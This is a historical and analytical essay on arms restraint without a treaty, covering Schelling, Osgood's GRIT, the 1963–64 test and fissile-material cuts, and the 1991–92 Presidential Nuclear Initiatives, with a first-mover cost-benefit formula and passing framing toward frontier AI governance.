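# Matched unilateral restraint without a treaty: the 1991 nuclear initiatives and frontier AI

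## What restraint without a treaty means, and when it pays to go first

Restraint without a treaty is a form of arms control in which a government announces that it will give up a weapon, a test or a production line and hopes that a rival will do something comparable. The best-known case dates from the autumn of 1991, when the United States and the Soviet Union each announced deep cuts in tactical nuclear weapons (those meant for use at sea or on or near a battlefield), without a treaty or inspections. The practice is older, and its theory goes back to a few American social scientists who, around 1960, were looking for a way to slow an arms race that formal negotiation was not slowing. The idea has lately returned in discussions of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, because companies and governments have promised restraint there too and no arms-control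 treaty covers it.

### The terms

A treaty is legally binding. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of August 5, 1963 prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. The negotiators left out underground tests because they could make no further progress on them, according to an official history posted online by the LBJ Presidential Library (2025). A political commitment is a government's public promise that is not legally binding. For instance, *Arms Control With and Without Agreements* (U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, 1984) describes the U.S. policy at the time of not undercutting SALT I and SALT II, two agreements on long-range nuclear weapons, as long as the Soviet Union showed equal restraint.

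A unilateral-reciprocal measure is a step that one side takes on its own while inviting the other to take a comparable one. The other side matches the measure by doing so. President Lyndon Johnson took such a step in his State of the Union message of January 1964. *LBJ will cut budget, nuclear output* (Smith, 1964) reported that Johnson ordered a 25 percent cut in the output of enriched uranium, a nuclear explosive, closed four reactors that made plutonium, and challenged the Soviet Union to do the same. A moratorium is a declared halt that another declaration can end, like the one on nuclear tests between 1958 and 1961.

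Verification means checking, by agreed means such as inspections, that the other side does what it promised. Compliance means keeping the promise, which a state can do or fail to do without others being able to tell. National technical means are a state's own ways of watching another, such as satellites and seismic sensors, and they need nobody's permission. During the test-ban talks, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered to accept two or three inspections. After the 1963 treaty, his government withdrew the offer and maintained that national seismic means were enough to verify a ban on all tests.

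### Tacit bargaining

The economist Thomas Schelling (2005), in *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, first published in *Daedalus* in fall 1960, used the nuclear test moratorium, still holding when he wrote, as an example of restraint without a treaty. The two governments had reached it without detailed negotiation or a document to ratify. Neither could inspect the other, so he could say only that both had probably kept it, except perhaps for the tests that are easiest to disguise. He thought it held because each side would probably resume testing if the other did, and he took that expectation to be the main sanction behind any arms control agreement, including a signed one.

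Tacit bargaining, in Schelling's sense, is how rivals reach an understanding through actions and hints, with little explicit negotiation. One side makes its offer by doing something or refraining from it, and continues only while the other does something comparable. This does not require goodwill. Schelling suspected that open distrust might even help, since people who pretend to trust each other have trouble seeing where their interests overlap. As existing examples, he noted that American bombers on patrol kept to lines that the Soviets could presumably recognize, and that neither side jammed the other's military communications.

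Without a treaty text to settle doubtful cases, the limit has to be one that both sides would identify on their own. Schelling wanted all-or-nothing limits, such as a border or the line between land and water. He argued that a halt to all nuclear tests would last better than one in which each side chose its own exempt yields, altitudes and test sites, because the two sides were unlikely to choose the same exemptions and ambiguous behavior would weaken the halt. Such a simple rule distributes advantages somewhat arbitrarily, which he counted partly in its favor because neither side could feel that the other had dictated the terms.

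Communicating intentions is harder without a treaty. In a formal negotiation the written words count even if the two sides privately understood them differently. Without a text, restraint depends entirely on the two sides understanding each other. Schelling imagined the United States shifting its effort toward missile submarines, because they can survive an attack and so need not fire early, and intending to continue only if the Soviet Union reshaped its forces in the same way. Soviet observers would see more submarines but might well miss both the motive and the condition. A government that goes first therefore has to explain exactly what it is doing, why, and what would count as reciprocation.

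### Osgood's graduated steps

Charles Osgood, a psychologist at the University of Illinois, turned this general idea into a procedure. The Harvard Crimson's *Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit of 'Unilateral Initiatives'* (1961) reports that he told a meeting at Harvard that every Cold War move had drawn a corresponding military reaction, so a system that responsive might also respond to steps to de-escalate. His 1962 book, *An Alternative to War or Surrender*, named the procedure graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction, or GRIT.

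Under this scheme, a government announces a conciliatory step in advance, publicizes it, if possible in the rival's own country, and invites the rival to reply in kind. The step has to be small and reversible enough not to endanger the security of the country taking it, but large and clear enough that the rival can't dismiss it as propaganda. If the rival responds with something comparable, the next step is bigger and riskier. If it doesn't, the government can reverse the step with little loss. The steps should also be of different types.

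Osgood's critics sometimes confused this with unilateral disarmament. In *Unilateral Initiatives*, an essay of the mid-1960s, the sociologist Irving Louis Horowitz defined unilateral disarmament as scrapping an arsenal whatever the opponent does, and an initiative as one limited step in a series. But he also held that an initiative is genuine only if it comes with no demand for reciprocal action, which conflicts with Schelling's view. Schelling's restraint is conditional from the start, and the rival is supposed to know that it will stop if the rival does not reciprocate. A rival may hear a stated condition as an ultimatum, but if there is no condition, it may accept the benefit and do nothing in return.

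Lindskold and Collins (1978), in *Inducing Cooperation by Groups and Individuals*, tested a strategy that sits between these positions. In their study, 32 groups and 32 individuals played 30 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other although both do better if both cooperate. Their opponent followed one of four programmed strategies. The GRIT strategy opened with a general statement of intent, announced its specific choices, and retaliated to some extent when a player exploited it. It drew more cooperation than tit-for-tat without communication, which repeated the player's last move. So announcing seems to help. But players learn the opponent's move after each round and can change course in the next, whereas governments with reactors and missiles can't verify each other's actions perfectly or reverse their own instantly.

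Initiatives only work if the other government is willing and able to follow. Horowitz's deeper complaint was that their advocates had assumed this, based on a supposed convergence between the American and Soviet economies. He also expected the initiatives to cause fear at home, especially among workers whose jobs depended on the Cold War. By then there was some evidence on whether the other government could and would follow.

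### The trial of 1963 and 1964

On June 10, 1963, in a speech at American University, President John Kennedy announced that the United States would halt nuclear tests in the atmosphere. Matthew Bunn writes in *Bold Initiatives to Reduce Tensions* (Belfer Center, 2013) that Kennedy was familiar with Osgood's book. The Soviet Union matched the halt, and the Limited Test Ban Treaty followed eight weeks after the speech. Bunn also lists reciprocal cuts in defense budgets, in troops in Central Europe and in the production of fissile material, the uranium and plutonium that fuel nuclear weapons.

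The production cuts are the best documented of these, and they did not go quite as the theory describes. The Soviet Union did not immediately meet Johnson's challenge of January 1964. On March 9 he wrote to Khrushchev to propose a joint announcement. Several of his officials worried about the slow reply, according to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note*. Messages crossed in mid-April. On April 20 Johnson told an Associated Press lunch that he had ordered a further reduction over four years. Together with the earlier cuts, it would reduce plutonium production by 20 percent and enriched uranium production by 40 percent.

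Khrushchev issued his statement in Moscow the same day. *Oral Message From Chairman Khrushchev to President Johnson* had set out its contents beforehand. The Soviet Union would stop building two large new plutonium reactors. Khrushchev gave no number for uranium, because he meant to set Soviet cuts against the output of the whole NATO alliance and knew nothing of French plans. The British prime minister, Alec Douglas-Home, had told him only in general terms that Britain would join in. Khrushchev described the arrangement as one of "mutual example" and denied that it was disarmament. He proposed trying the same approach on the foreign troops in East and West Germany.

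American output of fissile material kept falling well past the announced figures. Glenn Seaborg later told Johnson that seven of fourteen plutonium reactors had shut down and that uranium-235 production had fallen by two-thirds (*Letter From the Chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission*). Johnson wrote to Khrushchev's successor that both governments had trimmed their military budgets without a formal agreement, though he admitted the cuts were small (*Message From President Johnson to Chairman Kosygin*).

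It is harder to say whether any of this caused the thaw of those years. In "The Kennedy Experiment", the sociologist Amitai Etzioni treated the 1963 steps as a test of whether unilateral gestures can lower tension enough for negotiation to succeed, and he took the Soviet responses as support for the idea. Bunn agrees that the approach worked and faults Etzioni only for missing the steps under Johnson. But by the summer of 1963 the two sides had been working toward a test ban for eight years, and the Cuban missile crisis of the previous October had frightened both of them. Kennedy's halt may have sped up a treaty that was already within reach. Horowitz credits unilateral pressure with the test ban and the 1964 cuts only "in some measure", and notes that the Soviet Union was the first to urge a test ban.

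The 1964 cuts raise a different doubt, because the Americans had their own reasons to make them. A press report reproduced in Real Time 1960s' *LBJ Pushes Congress to Act Now* calls the January reactor closures "long-expected", Johnson himself attacked the arms race as wasteful, and the later cuts suggest the country had more material than it could use. Khrushchev agreed in principle through private letters before either leader spoke on April 20, so the second round was closer to an unsigned bargain than to one side leading and the other following. On this evidence, the method let two governments quickly do what each was already inclined to do, without ratification, but it does not show that a gesture can change an unwilling rival's mind.

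### Arms control without agreements

Twenty years later Kenneth Adelman, who ran the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency under President Ronald Reagan, returned to the method from the opposite political direction. His later memoir, reviewed in Reason's *Good Sense, Bad Delivery* (1990), is subtitled "A Skeptic's Account". In the agency's paper he complained that treaties took years to negotiate and limited little. SALT II had taken almost seven years. Since the strategic arms talks opened in 1969, the number of American missile warheads had doubled and the Soviet number had quadrupled.

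Adelman proposed that each side adopt, as national policy, measures that made nuclear war less likely or cut weapons, after consulting the other but without necessarily signing anything. Such policies would be quicker to reach than treaties, easier to adapt to new circumstances, and free of the long arguments over which weapons to count. As precedents, he cited the United States' renunciation of nuclear weapons in space in 1962, five years before the Outer Space Treaty, and NATO's own decision to withdraw 2,400 nuclear weapons. He doubted that the NATO cut would have happened if it had depended on a treaty. He observed that negotiations sometimes keep obsolete weapons in service because somebody wants them as leverage.

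Still, Adelman opposed halting a weapons program to encourage talks. No labor union, he wrote, would scrap its strike fund to improve the mood before a negotiation, and the Soviets would take whatever they could get for nothing. This is in some tension with unilateral-reciprocal measures, which all risk giving something for nothing. His examples resolve most of that tension because they are steps that the United States or NATO wanted to take anyway, or that held only while the Soviet Union did the same.

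He expected conservatives to fear that the restraint would turn out to be one-sided, and liberals to suspect a quiet way of killing arms control. He replied to the liberals that parallel policies would supplement treaties, and admitted that nobody would ever hold a parade for such policies. The New York Review of Books wrote that the version published in *Foreign Affairs* was one of two articles that together resembled a coherent campaign for a new approach, ahead of a meeting of American and Soviet foreign ministers that January. When East and West did begin cutting forces without agreements at the end of the Cold War, Bunn insisted in *Arms Control's Enduring Worth* that negotiators still had a job to do.

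### The first mover's calculation

Osgood's hope and Adelman's worry fit into one inequality. Take doing nothing as the zero point. Let *b* be what the first mover gains if the other side matches, *c* what it loses if the other side does not, and *p* the probability of a match. The expected value of going first is then

*pb* − (1 − *p*)*c*

and going first beats doing nothing when this is above zero. Collecting the terms in *p* gives *p*(*b* + *c*) > *c*, or

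*p* > *c* / (*b* + *c*).

Now fix *b* at 10 and vary the loss.

| Loss if unmatched (*c*) | Going first pays when | Expected value at *p* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | *p* is above one third | 2.5 |
| 40 | *p* is above 0.8 | −15 |
| 0 | there is any chance of a match | 5 |
| −2 | always | 6 |

A negative loss is quite common. It means that the step would be worth taking even if the rival did not follow, for instance because the weapon is dangerous to store or the factory makes material nobody needs. The first mover then does not need to judge whether its rival will follow. The loss from the American cuts of 1964 was probably close to zero, and could have been either positive or negative.

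The arithmetic also explains why Osgood wanted small steps. Suppose that *c* is 40 and the rival is equally likely to be a government that will match everything or one that will match nothing. One big step has an expected value of −15. If the first mover instead divides it into ten equal steps, each worth 1 if matched and −4 if not, and stops at the first refusal, it gains 10 against the cooperative government and loses 4 against the other. The expected value rises to 3, and starting is justified if the probability that the rival is cooperative is above 4/14, or about 0.29. This assumes that restraint can be divided into ten equal parts, which may not be true of a test ban, for example. Osgood's steps also grow as the exchange goes on, so a rival could match the early ones and then cheat on a large one.

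The formula ignores the link between *p* and *c*. A step that gives up nothing proves little, so lowering *c* may also lower *p*. The formula also values doing nothing at zero, but doing nothing may be worth less than that if the race is getting more dangerous by itself, or more if the rival is about to go first.

In a third outcome, the rival claims to match but does not. The first mover may then lose more than *c*, because it holds back until it finds out. Adelman listed the military risk of violations detected late or never among the things a president must weigh before calling an agreement verifiable. Schelling made the related point that the fewer weapons each side has, the more a cheat gains from a few extra.

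Other countries matter too. Khrushchev would not settle the size of his uranium cut without knowing what France would do. When the 1964 cuts were announced, China declared that the United States had deceived the Soviet Union.

### Four questions for every case

The historical record usually contains answers to four simpler questions, though nobody can read *b*, *c* and *p* off it. The questions apply to reactors, germ weapons and AI models alike. What did a side lose if the other did not match its restraint? Could the other side see the restraint? How long was the reversal time, meaning the time a side needs to undo its restraint and regain what it gave up? What did the parties write down?

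The cost, *c* in the formula, depends as much on what a side keeps as on what it gives up. In 1964 Johnson noted that the two countries had already produced explosive force equal to ten tons of TNT for every person on earth. With stockpiles that large, a few years of slower production would have made little difference even if the other side had not matched it.

Each side needs to see what the other has cut, so that the second can match the first and the first can know it has been matched. This was a weakness of the 1964 cuts. A press report from the day of the announcement, reproduced in Real Time 1960s' *LBJ Addresses AP Luncheon in New York*, noted that there was no provision for inspection and that nobody knew how the cut would affect total Soviet output. Johnson had suggested that the United States might accept inspection of closed plants. The Soviet reply ignored this, and the ambassador,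 Anatoly Dobrynin, told an American official that traditional Soviet policy was "no inspection without actual disarmament", according to the source notes in the U.S. State Department's *Arms Control and Disarmament*.

A first mover that can undo its step quickly loses little if the rival doesn't match it, which is what Osgood relied on. But quick reversal also makes the promise less reassuring to the rival, who has to assume that the restraint could end overnight. Reversal time matters most in comparison with detection time, because a side that can restart before anyone notices has an advantage that no announcement removes.

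A written agreement settles what would count as a breach, though Schelling put less weight on paper than on clear understanding. An announcement has no text that both sides have agreed on, but it can still contain numbers and dates. Johnson gave percentages and a four-year period, and Khrushchev named two reactors, so an outsider could at least have asked whether construction had stopped. Khrushchev's uranium promise had no figure in it, so the Soviet Union could have kept it by cutting production by half or by a hundredth.

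## How the 1991 pledges were made and what they promised

On September 27, 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced on television that the United States would destroy all its ground-launched tactical nuclear weapons and take tactical weapons off its ships. Eight days later the Soviet president, Mikhail Gorbachev, promised much the same. Bush announced further cuts on January 28, 1992, and Boris Yeltsin, by then the president of an independent Russia, answered the next day. Officials and historians call these four announcements the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, or PNIs.

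Bush told Gorbachev about his plan only on the morning of the speech, so 1991 is a clearer example of one side going first than the cuts of April 1964. Much of the evidence on the American side comes from *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992* (Koch 2012). Susan Koch worked on arms control in the U.S. government from 1982 to 2007 and interviewed the American officials involved. Because those officials helped create the initiatives, they may be biased when they call them a success.

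### The coup and the warheads

In August 1991 the Soviet Union was close to breaking up. Gorbachev had spent months on a treaty that would turn the country into a looser confederation, and eight republics were due to sign on August 20. On August 19 hard-liners tried to overthrow him. Yeltsin, whom Russians had elected president of their republic in June, led the opposition to the coup, and it collapsed within three days.

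During the first 24 hours of the coup, American officials did not know whether Gorbachev, the plotters or the general staff controlled the Soviet nuclear arsenal, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Bush Acted to Help Gorbachev Control A-Arms*. After the coup, the leaders of Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan, which all had nuclear weapons on their soil, wanted a say in managing them. When Secretary of State James Baker visited in September, the republics accepted central control in principle, but President Nursultan Nazarbayev told him that Kazakhstan intended to keep its weapons.

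Tactical, or short-range, weapons worried the Americans most. The Soviet Union had an estimated 27,000 nuclear warheads, and far more short-range ones than the United States. The short-range warheads were widely scattered, and smaller and easier to move than those of long-range missiles. Bush said in his speech that he did not believe the coup had put America at greater risk of attack, and Dick Cheney, the secretary of defense, called the chance of an unauthorized launch relatively small. But Cheney could not predict who would be in charge in two or three years, and a negotiation could easily have taken that long.

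### What the United States no longer needed

American tactical nuclear weapons in Europe had been losing their purpose since the Berlin Wall fell in November 1989. In May 1990 Bush canceled the successor to the short-range Lance missile and a new generation of nuclear artillery warheads. That July the NATO allies called for removing nuclear artillery from Europe, but only through an agreement with Moscow. Once Germany was united, short-range weapons fired from its territory would also have exploded there.

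South Korea, which was trying to engage the North, also suggested that the United States remove its nuclear weapons from the country. Brent Scowcroft, Bush's national security adviser, feared that the North would see a withdrawal from Korea alone as the start of an American departure. A worldwide withdrawal avoided that problem. It also helped the Navy, because several countries were reluctant to let ships with nuclear weapons into their ports, and commanders found the procedures for handling the weapons burdensome. Many senior naval officers wanted to get rid of every nuclear weapon except the long-range missiles on submarines.

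General Colin Powell, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought the Army's nuclear shells were trouble-prone, expensive to modernize and pointless now that conventional weapons were so accurate. The Gulf War in early 1991 strengthened the last argument. But when he proposed eliminating the shells that spring, months before the September announcement, Cheney and the heads of all four services opposed him.

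For long-range weapons, the main argument came from a review of the American nuclear war plan, which Cheney ordered in November 1989 and his staff finished in April 1991. The review concluded that the United States had far more such weapons than it needed to deter the Soviet Union, even after the cuts in START, the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty that Bush and Gorbachev signed that July. There was also pressure from Congress. Earlier in September the Senate had voted against funding mobile versions of two land-based missiles and a new short-range missile for bombers. Bush canceled all three. Cheney estimated that this would save $20.2 billion over the life of the programs, but little in the short run.

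### Three weeks in September

Bush and Scowcroft talked over possible cuts at the president's summer home in Maine around Labor Day. Scowcroft suggested giving up all tactical nuclear weapons except those delivered by aircraft. On September 5, Bush raised the question at a National Security Council meeting. Robert Gates, Scowcroft's deputy, recalled that Bush asked whether the military could do something that would save money and show that the United States recognized the world had changed. Bush also wanted the credit for leading. Scowcroft said later that the president did not want Congress, the budget or Pentagon resistance to determine what he did.

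Powell passed the order to the director of his staff, who gave it to Brigadier General Gary Curtin, until recently the Joint Chiefs' representative at the START talks. Curtin met colleagues from the four services on the morning of September 6. At first they wanted to hold weapons back to trade with the Soviets later, a habit Kenneth Adelman had complained about in the 1980s. Curtin told them Powell wanted steps the United States could take immediately. They wrote an ambitious list in a few days, with little discussion of its purpose, and to their surprise Powell accepted all of it.

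Military planners would normally have cleared such a list with the Defense Department's civilian policy staff, but this time the civilians saw it only when Cheney sent it to a handful of them. This group agreed to withdraw all ground-launched and naval tactical weapons, but wanted to store a significant portion of both in case the country needed them again. Cheney chose a middle course, in which the United States would destroy all the ground-launched warheads and about half of the naval ones and store the rest.

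The civilians, who of the officials involved were the least eager to give up the weapons, also added a public challenge to Moscow to take the same steps. The White House, the Joint Staff and the services had planned only American actions, though they hoped for a Soviet response. The civilians were thinking mainly of the security of Soviet warheads, but they also liked cutting arms without a treaty, because in negotiations each side tended to freeze its stocks to avoid giving anything away.

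Few others knew about the package. The State Department's arms control staff and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency took no part in designing it, and a few of their officials heard of it only days before the speech. The CIA supplied data on Soviet forces without learning why. Bush approved the proposals without changes.

On September 27 Bush began telephoning allies shortly after seven in the morning. He started by telling the French president, François Mitterrand, and the British prime minister, John Major, that the plan did not include their countries' nuclear forces. Bush reached Gorbachev at 9:22, according to the White House's *Memorandum of Telephone Conversation* (1991). Gorbachev had the American letter and had already asked his ministries for a first analysis. He wanted to be sure that Bush was acting unilaterally and only asking Moscow to consider steps of its own, and Bush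 confirmed this. Gorbachev said his answer in principle was positive. They then agreed on how Bush would describe the Soviet reaction on television that night.

Gorbachev also asked whether the plan covered the other nuclear powers, nuclear testing and the fleet. Bush said he was not calling on Britain or France to do anything, was reluctant on testing, and had included weapons on aircraft carriers but not the missile submarines. At this point Gorbachev knew the plan from a letter and a half-hour conversation. Nobody on the Soviet side had known about it three days earlier, so he could not have objected to any of it then.

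Air & Space Forces Magazine's *When the Nuke Plan Changed* (2011) contrasts the nearly a decade that START took with the roughly three weeks that the PNI package took. The contrast is fair, but the three weeks cover only the last stage. The war-plan review had run for seventeen months, Powell had made his case in the spring, and Scowcroft had wanted a ban on nuclear cruise missiles aboard ships since the mid-1980s. The package was also quicker to write because it left out agreed definitions, inspections and the other side's consent, which were the hardest parts of START.

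### Gorbachev's answer

On September 28, without waiting for a Soviet reply, Cheney signed the order to take American bombers off alert, and by that evening none remained on alert. Since 1957 a large part of the bomber force had stood fueled and armed, with crews close by, ready to take off within minutes.

A delegation under Reginald Bartholomew, an under secretary of state, landed in Moscow on October 5 to explain the American plan and press for a good response. Soon after he arrived, the Soviet Foreign Ministry handed him the text of the speech Gorbachev would give that evening. Koch writes that the Soviet response was faster, broader and more positive than even the most optimistic American official would have predicted.

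Gorbachev promised to destroy all nuclear artillery shells, warheads for tactical missiles and nuclear mines, and to take tactical weapons off ships and submarines. In November 1991, the CIA estimated that carrying out these pledges would destroy almost 75 percent of the Soviet stock of tactical warheads, according to an excerpt on the website of the Roy Rosenzweig Center for History and New Media. The agency doubted that Gorbachev could do it without American help.

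Gorbachev's reasons were partly similar to Bush's. Koch argues, relying on a former CIA official, that Ukraine and Belarus might have refused to hand over weapons that would simply add to Russia's arsenal, but would be more willing to give up weapons that were going to be destroyed under an arrangement with the United States. If so, the American step made it easier for Gorbachev to collect Soviet warheads. The CIA thought he had aimed the speed and scope of his reply mainly at Washington, because he had to re-establish himself as a leader after the coup. He also did not have to reverse his position, because Bush had taken up proposals Gorbachev had made years earlier, according to the National Security Archive (2016), a research institute that publishes declassified documents. The Soviet defense minister, Yevgeny Shaposhnikov, had suggested a ban on tactical nuclear weapons to Baker weeks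 before Bush's speech.

The next day Bartholomew and Soviet deputy foreign minister Alexei Obukhov spent the working day discussing the practical side of the two programs, according to the National Security Archive's *Record of the Main Content of Consultations* (1991). The two governments agreed to report to each other on their progress but did not write a joint text. Gorbachev's prepared speech had suggested that the sides could agree on procedures and timing through consultations, but he left that sentence out when he spoke on television.

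### The second round and START II

Eleven republics confirmed the end of the Soviet Union on December 21, and Gorbachev resigned four days later. Bush announced his second set of measures, all concerning long-range forces, in his State of the Union address in January. Koch traces most of them to work on the defense budget, at a time when Congress and the public wanted savings from the end of the Cold War. Unlike the first set, they did not come from a secret group.

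Yeltsin knew more in advance than Gorbachev had. He said in his speech that the two governments were consulting constantly, and his answer covered ten headings, from warheads to the defense budget. This second exchange was closer than the first to the mutual example of 1964. Yeltsin's motives seem to have been largely economic, since Russia could not afford Soviet levels of military spending. His foreign minister, Andrei Kozyrev, had given the Americans another reason in October, saying that Russia had to accept deep cuts if it wanted Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan to give up the weapons on their soil.

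In both speeches, Bush proposed an agreement to eliminate all land-based missiles with more than one warhead. An attacker could destroy many warheads by hitting one such missile, so its owner would be tempted to fire it early in a crisis. Gorbachev did not respond to the idea in October and instead suggested negotiating cuts of about half in all long-range forces. In January Bush said that if the former Soviet states gave up all their land-based multiple-warhead missiles, the United States would scrap its Peacekeeper missiles, leave one warhead on each Minuteman, cut submarine warheads by about a third, and shift many bombers to mainly conventional use.

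That offer became the core of START II, which the two presidents signed in January 1993. Negotiating it took only about a year, partly because the negotiators could borrow START's verification rules. The treaty would have limited each side to 3,000 to 3,500 warheads, but it never entered into force. Both sides wanted a treaty, not just public pledges, for the forces they relied on most.

### The four announcements side by side

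The table lists what each leader promised. The last row shows the offers that depended on the other side agreeing or taking a matching step.

| | Bush, Sept. 27, 1991 | Gorbachev, Oct. 5, 1991 | Bush, Jan. 28, 1992 | Yeltsin, Jan. 29, 1992 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground-launched tactical weapons | Destroy all: about 1,000 artillery rounds and 700 Lance warheads in Europe, 400 more warheads in the United States | Destroy all artillery shells, tactical missile warheads and mines; store air-defense warheads and destroy "a portion" | None | Confirm Gorbachev's pledge; destroy half of the air-defense warheads |
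| Naval tactical weapons | Remove all from surface ships, attack submarines and land-based naval aircraft; destroy about half and store the rest | Remove all from the same places; destroy a portion and store the rest | None | Destroy one third |
| Air-launched tactical weapons | Cancel a planned missile; keep the bombs | None | None | Destroy half |
| Land-based long-range missiles | Take 450 Minuteman II missiles off alert; cancel two mobile missile programs | Take 503 missiles off alert; cancel a small mobile missile; keep rail-based missiles at their bases and add no more | Cancel the small single-warhead missile; stop making Peacekeepers | Reach START's warhead limit in three years instead of seven |
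| Bombers | End bomber alert; cancel a short-range missile | Keep bombers off alert; cancel a similar missile | Stop B-2 production at 20 aircraft; buy no more advanced cruise missiles | Stop making two heavy bombers and existing types of air-launched cruise missile |
| Submarines and sea-launched missiles | None | Retire three more missile submarines | Stop making new warheads for submarine missiles | Cut submarine patrols further; stop making long-range nuclear cruise missiles for ships and submarines |
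| Other | Put all long-range forces under one command | Halt nuclear tests for one year; cut to 5,000 long-range warheads | None | Stop making weapons-grade plutonium by 2000 |
| Only with the other side | Eliminate multiple-warhead land missiles; talks on warhead safety and missile defense | Destroy all naval tactical weapons; store those of tactical aircraft centrally | The terms that became START II | Destroy all long-range sea-launched nuclear cruise missiles; end submarine missile patrols; cut to 2,000–2,500 long-range warheads each |

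Most of the pledges on each side were unconditional, but the conditional ones are easily mistaken for unconditional ones. Air & Space Forces Magazine, for instance, credits Yeltsin with promising to destroy Russia's sea-launched cruise missiles, but he offered that only if the United States did the same, which it did not intend to do. Several of the other conditional offers were long-standing Soviet positions. The offer to move the weapons of tactical aircraft into central storage would have required taking American bombs out of Europe, which NATO rejected. Koch suspects that Moscow expected the refusal.

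NATO did cut those bombs on its own. Its defense ministers met in Sicily on October 17 and 18 and announced a large reduction, which press reports put at half of about 1,400. Nobody had promised this in September, and Gorbachev had not offered an unconditional cut of the same kind.

The two sides did not try to match each other weapon for weapon. Bush asked the Soviets to destroy their nuclear land mines and nuclear air-defense warheads, although the United States had none left to destroy. He also took American bombers off alert and asked the Soviets to keep their mobile missiles at their bases in return, since the Soviets did not routinely keep bombers on alert and the Americans had no mobile missiles. Gorbachev agreed to this for the missiles on trains but made no such promise about the ones on trucks. Whether his response matched the American step is a matter of opinion, and there was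 no agreed text to settle it.

The wording was also loose. Bush said that the United States would destroy "many" of its naval and ground-based warheads, and Powell explained the next day that this meant about half of the naval ones. Gorbachev's "portion" had no number until Yeltsin gave fractions in January, and these were hard to check because the totals were secret. Neither autumn speech set a deadline for destroying the tactical warheads. The term "central storage" may have misled the Americans most. Many took it to mean a few depots far from operational bases, but in Soviet practice it seems to have meant only that a different directorate of the Defense Ministry had custody.

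### Concessions and cheap steps

Some of these promises required no real change because they described what was already the case. In January 1992, Bush said he would stop making a warhead that came from a plant at Rocky Flats, Colorado. The FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency had raided the plant in June 1989 over environmental violations, and weapons production had stopped there that November. Gorbachev promised to take Soviet bombers off alert, but they were not routinely on alert.

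Other promises covered changes that a treaty or a budget was going to bring about anyway. The 450 Minuteman II missiles were due for elimination under START. Taking them off alert meant removing code units from the launch control centers, which took about an hour at each, and the Air Force could have put them back as quickly. It saved no money, because crews still had to be on duty. The mobile missile programs had just lost their funding in the Senate, and officials doubted that any community in the country would accept such missiles. START also already required the Soviet Union to retire the submarines that Gorbachev named, and the country probably could not afford more warheads than his limit of 5,000 allowed.

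Gorbachev told Bush in Madrid on October 29 that the 503 missiles carried 1,154 warheads, according to the National Security Archive's *Gorbachev's report on the Soviet steps* (1991). But an American assessment written two days later, which appears in The Black Vault's *Gorbachev's Response to the US Nuclear Initiative*, found that he had counted from September 1990, so the total included some missiles that were already out of service. In January, Yeltsin said that about 600 missiles on land and at sea were off alert. He was probably describing the same missiles again, since Gorbachev's 503 plus the 92 on the six retired submarines comes to 595.

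The remaining pledges mostly concerned tactical weapons. The United States pledged to destroy about 2,100 ground-launched warheads and remove nuclear weapons from its surface fleet, and the Soviet Union pledged to destroy most of a much larger stock. These were physical changes that neither START nor any other treaty required, and destroying a warhead takes much longer to undo than removing a launch code. The United States also took its bombers off alert, which was a real change, though the Air Force could have reversed it fairly quickly.

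Even these steps involved little military sacrifice. Cheney said that week that the short-range weapons no longer had any military value. The package also left Trident missiles untouched, and the Los Angeles Times' *Global Nuclear Threat Eased, Hardly Ended* pointed out that those on a single submarine could still destroy the 50 largest Soviet cities. The cuts were still worthwhile because Bush wanted Soviet warheads moved out of the republics and into secure storage or a dismantling plant, and cuts that suited Gorbachev served that purpose as well as painful ones would have.

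### Did it pay to go first?

Everyone Koch interviewed from the American side said the government was fully prepared to carry out its measures alone. They were recalling a success twenty years later, which may have shaped their answers, but the record from 1991 supports them. In his speech, Bush attached no conditions to the cuts. He confirmed to Gorbachev that they were unilateral, and the United States took its bombers off alert a week before Moscow replied.

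The first mover's calculation points the same way. Rearranged to show how large a loss *c* the first mover can accept, given the gain *b* and the probability *p* of a match, its condition is

*c* < *pb*/(1 − *p*).

Suppose Bush's advisers thought a match only 30 percent likely. The package was then worth announcing if the loss from acting alone was less than about 43 percent of the gain from a match. At 10 percent, the loss had to be below about 11 percent of the gain. Nobody seems to have recorded such an estimate, but the advisers were surprised by how much Gorbachev offered, so they can't have thought a full match certain. They went ahead without sounding him out, which makes sense if they expected acting alone to do almost no harm, or even some good.

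The designers of the package appear to have sorted the weapons by this rule, though they did not say so. The United States acted alone on weapons it wanted to be rid of regardless, such as artillery shells, and asked for an agreement where it would have lost something by acting alone, as with the Peacekeeper and the submarine warheads. The naval weapons fell in between, and Cheney destroyed half of them and kept the rest.

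Gorbachev then offered to eliminate all naval tactical weapons if the United States did the same. In the formula, *p* was now close to one, but the United States still declined. The Defense Department regarded the nuclear Tomahawk, a cruise missile it had just put into storage, as part of its protection of Asian allies, and a Soviet cut would not have replaced it. Cheney considered *b* negative for this weapon, so no Soviet response could have made the trade worthwhile.

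Waiting was also risky. Bush thought he had a chance of a Soviet response only if he acted while Gorbachev and Yeltsin were still in power, and each month of delay risked more republics claiming the weapons on their soil. Going first was therefore worth more than the formula gives.

It is less clear how much the American step changed what Moscow did. Gorbachev had wanted many of these cuts for years, and his country was running out of money. But the Los Angeles Times noted that he still had to sell any arms control proposal to his own officers, and a matching American cut presumably made that easier. The stronger argument for American influence concerns the Soviet republics. Without the American example, Ukraine could have seen a promise to collect and destroy the weapons as Moscow disarming its neighbors. Both arguments rest on inferences by American observers, and neither proves that Gorbachev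 would have held back if Bush had said nothing.

Koch attributes the PNIs to an unusual combination of conditions. Bush knew the subject well, had very high approval ratings and had advisers who worked together. The Soviet bloc was collapsing too quickly for long deliberation. The Gulf War had just shown what American conventional forces could do, and support for new nuclear weapons was falling in Congress and among the allies. In 2012 she ranked the president's leadership and the changes in Europe as the most important conditions. In *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992* (Koch 2018), a shorter paper with the same title, she calls only the changes in Europe and the Soviet Union critical, and adds that Gorbachev and Yeltsin also seem to have seen a need and an opportunity.

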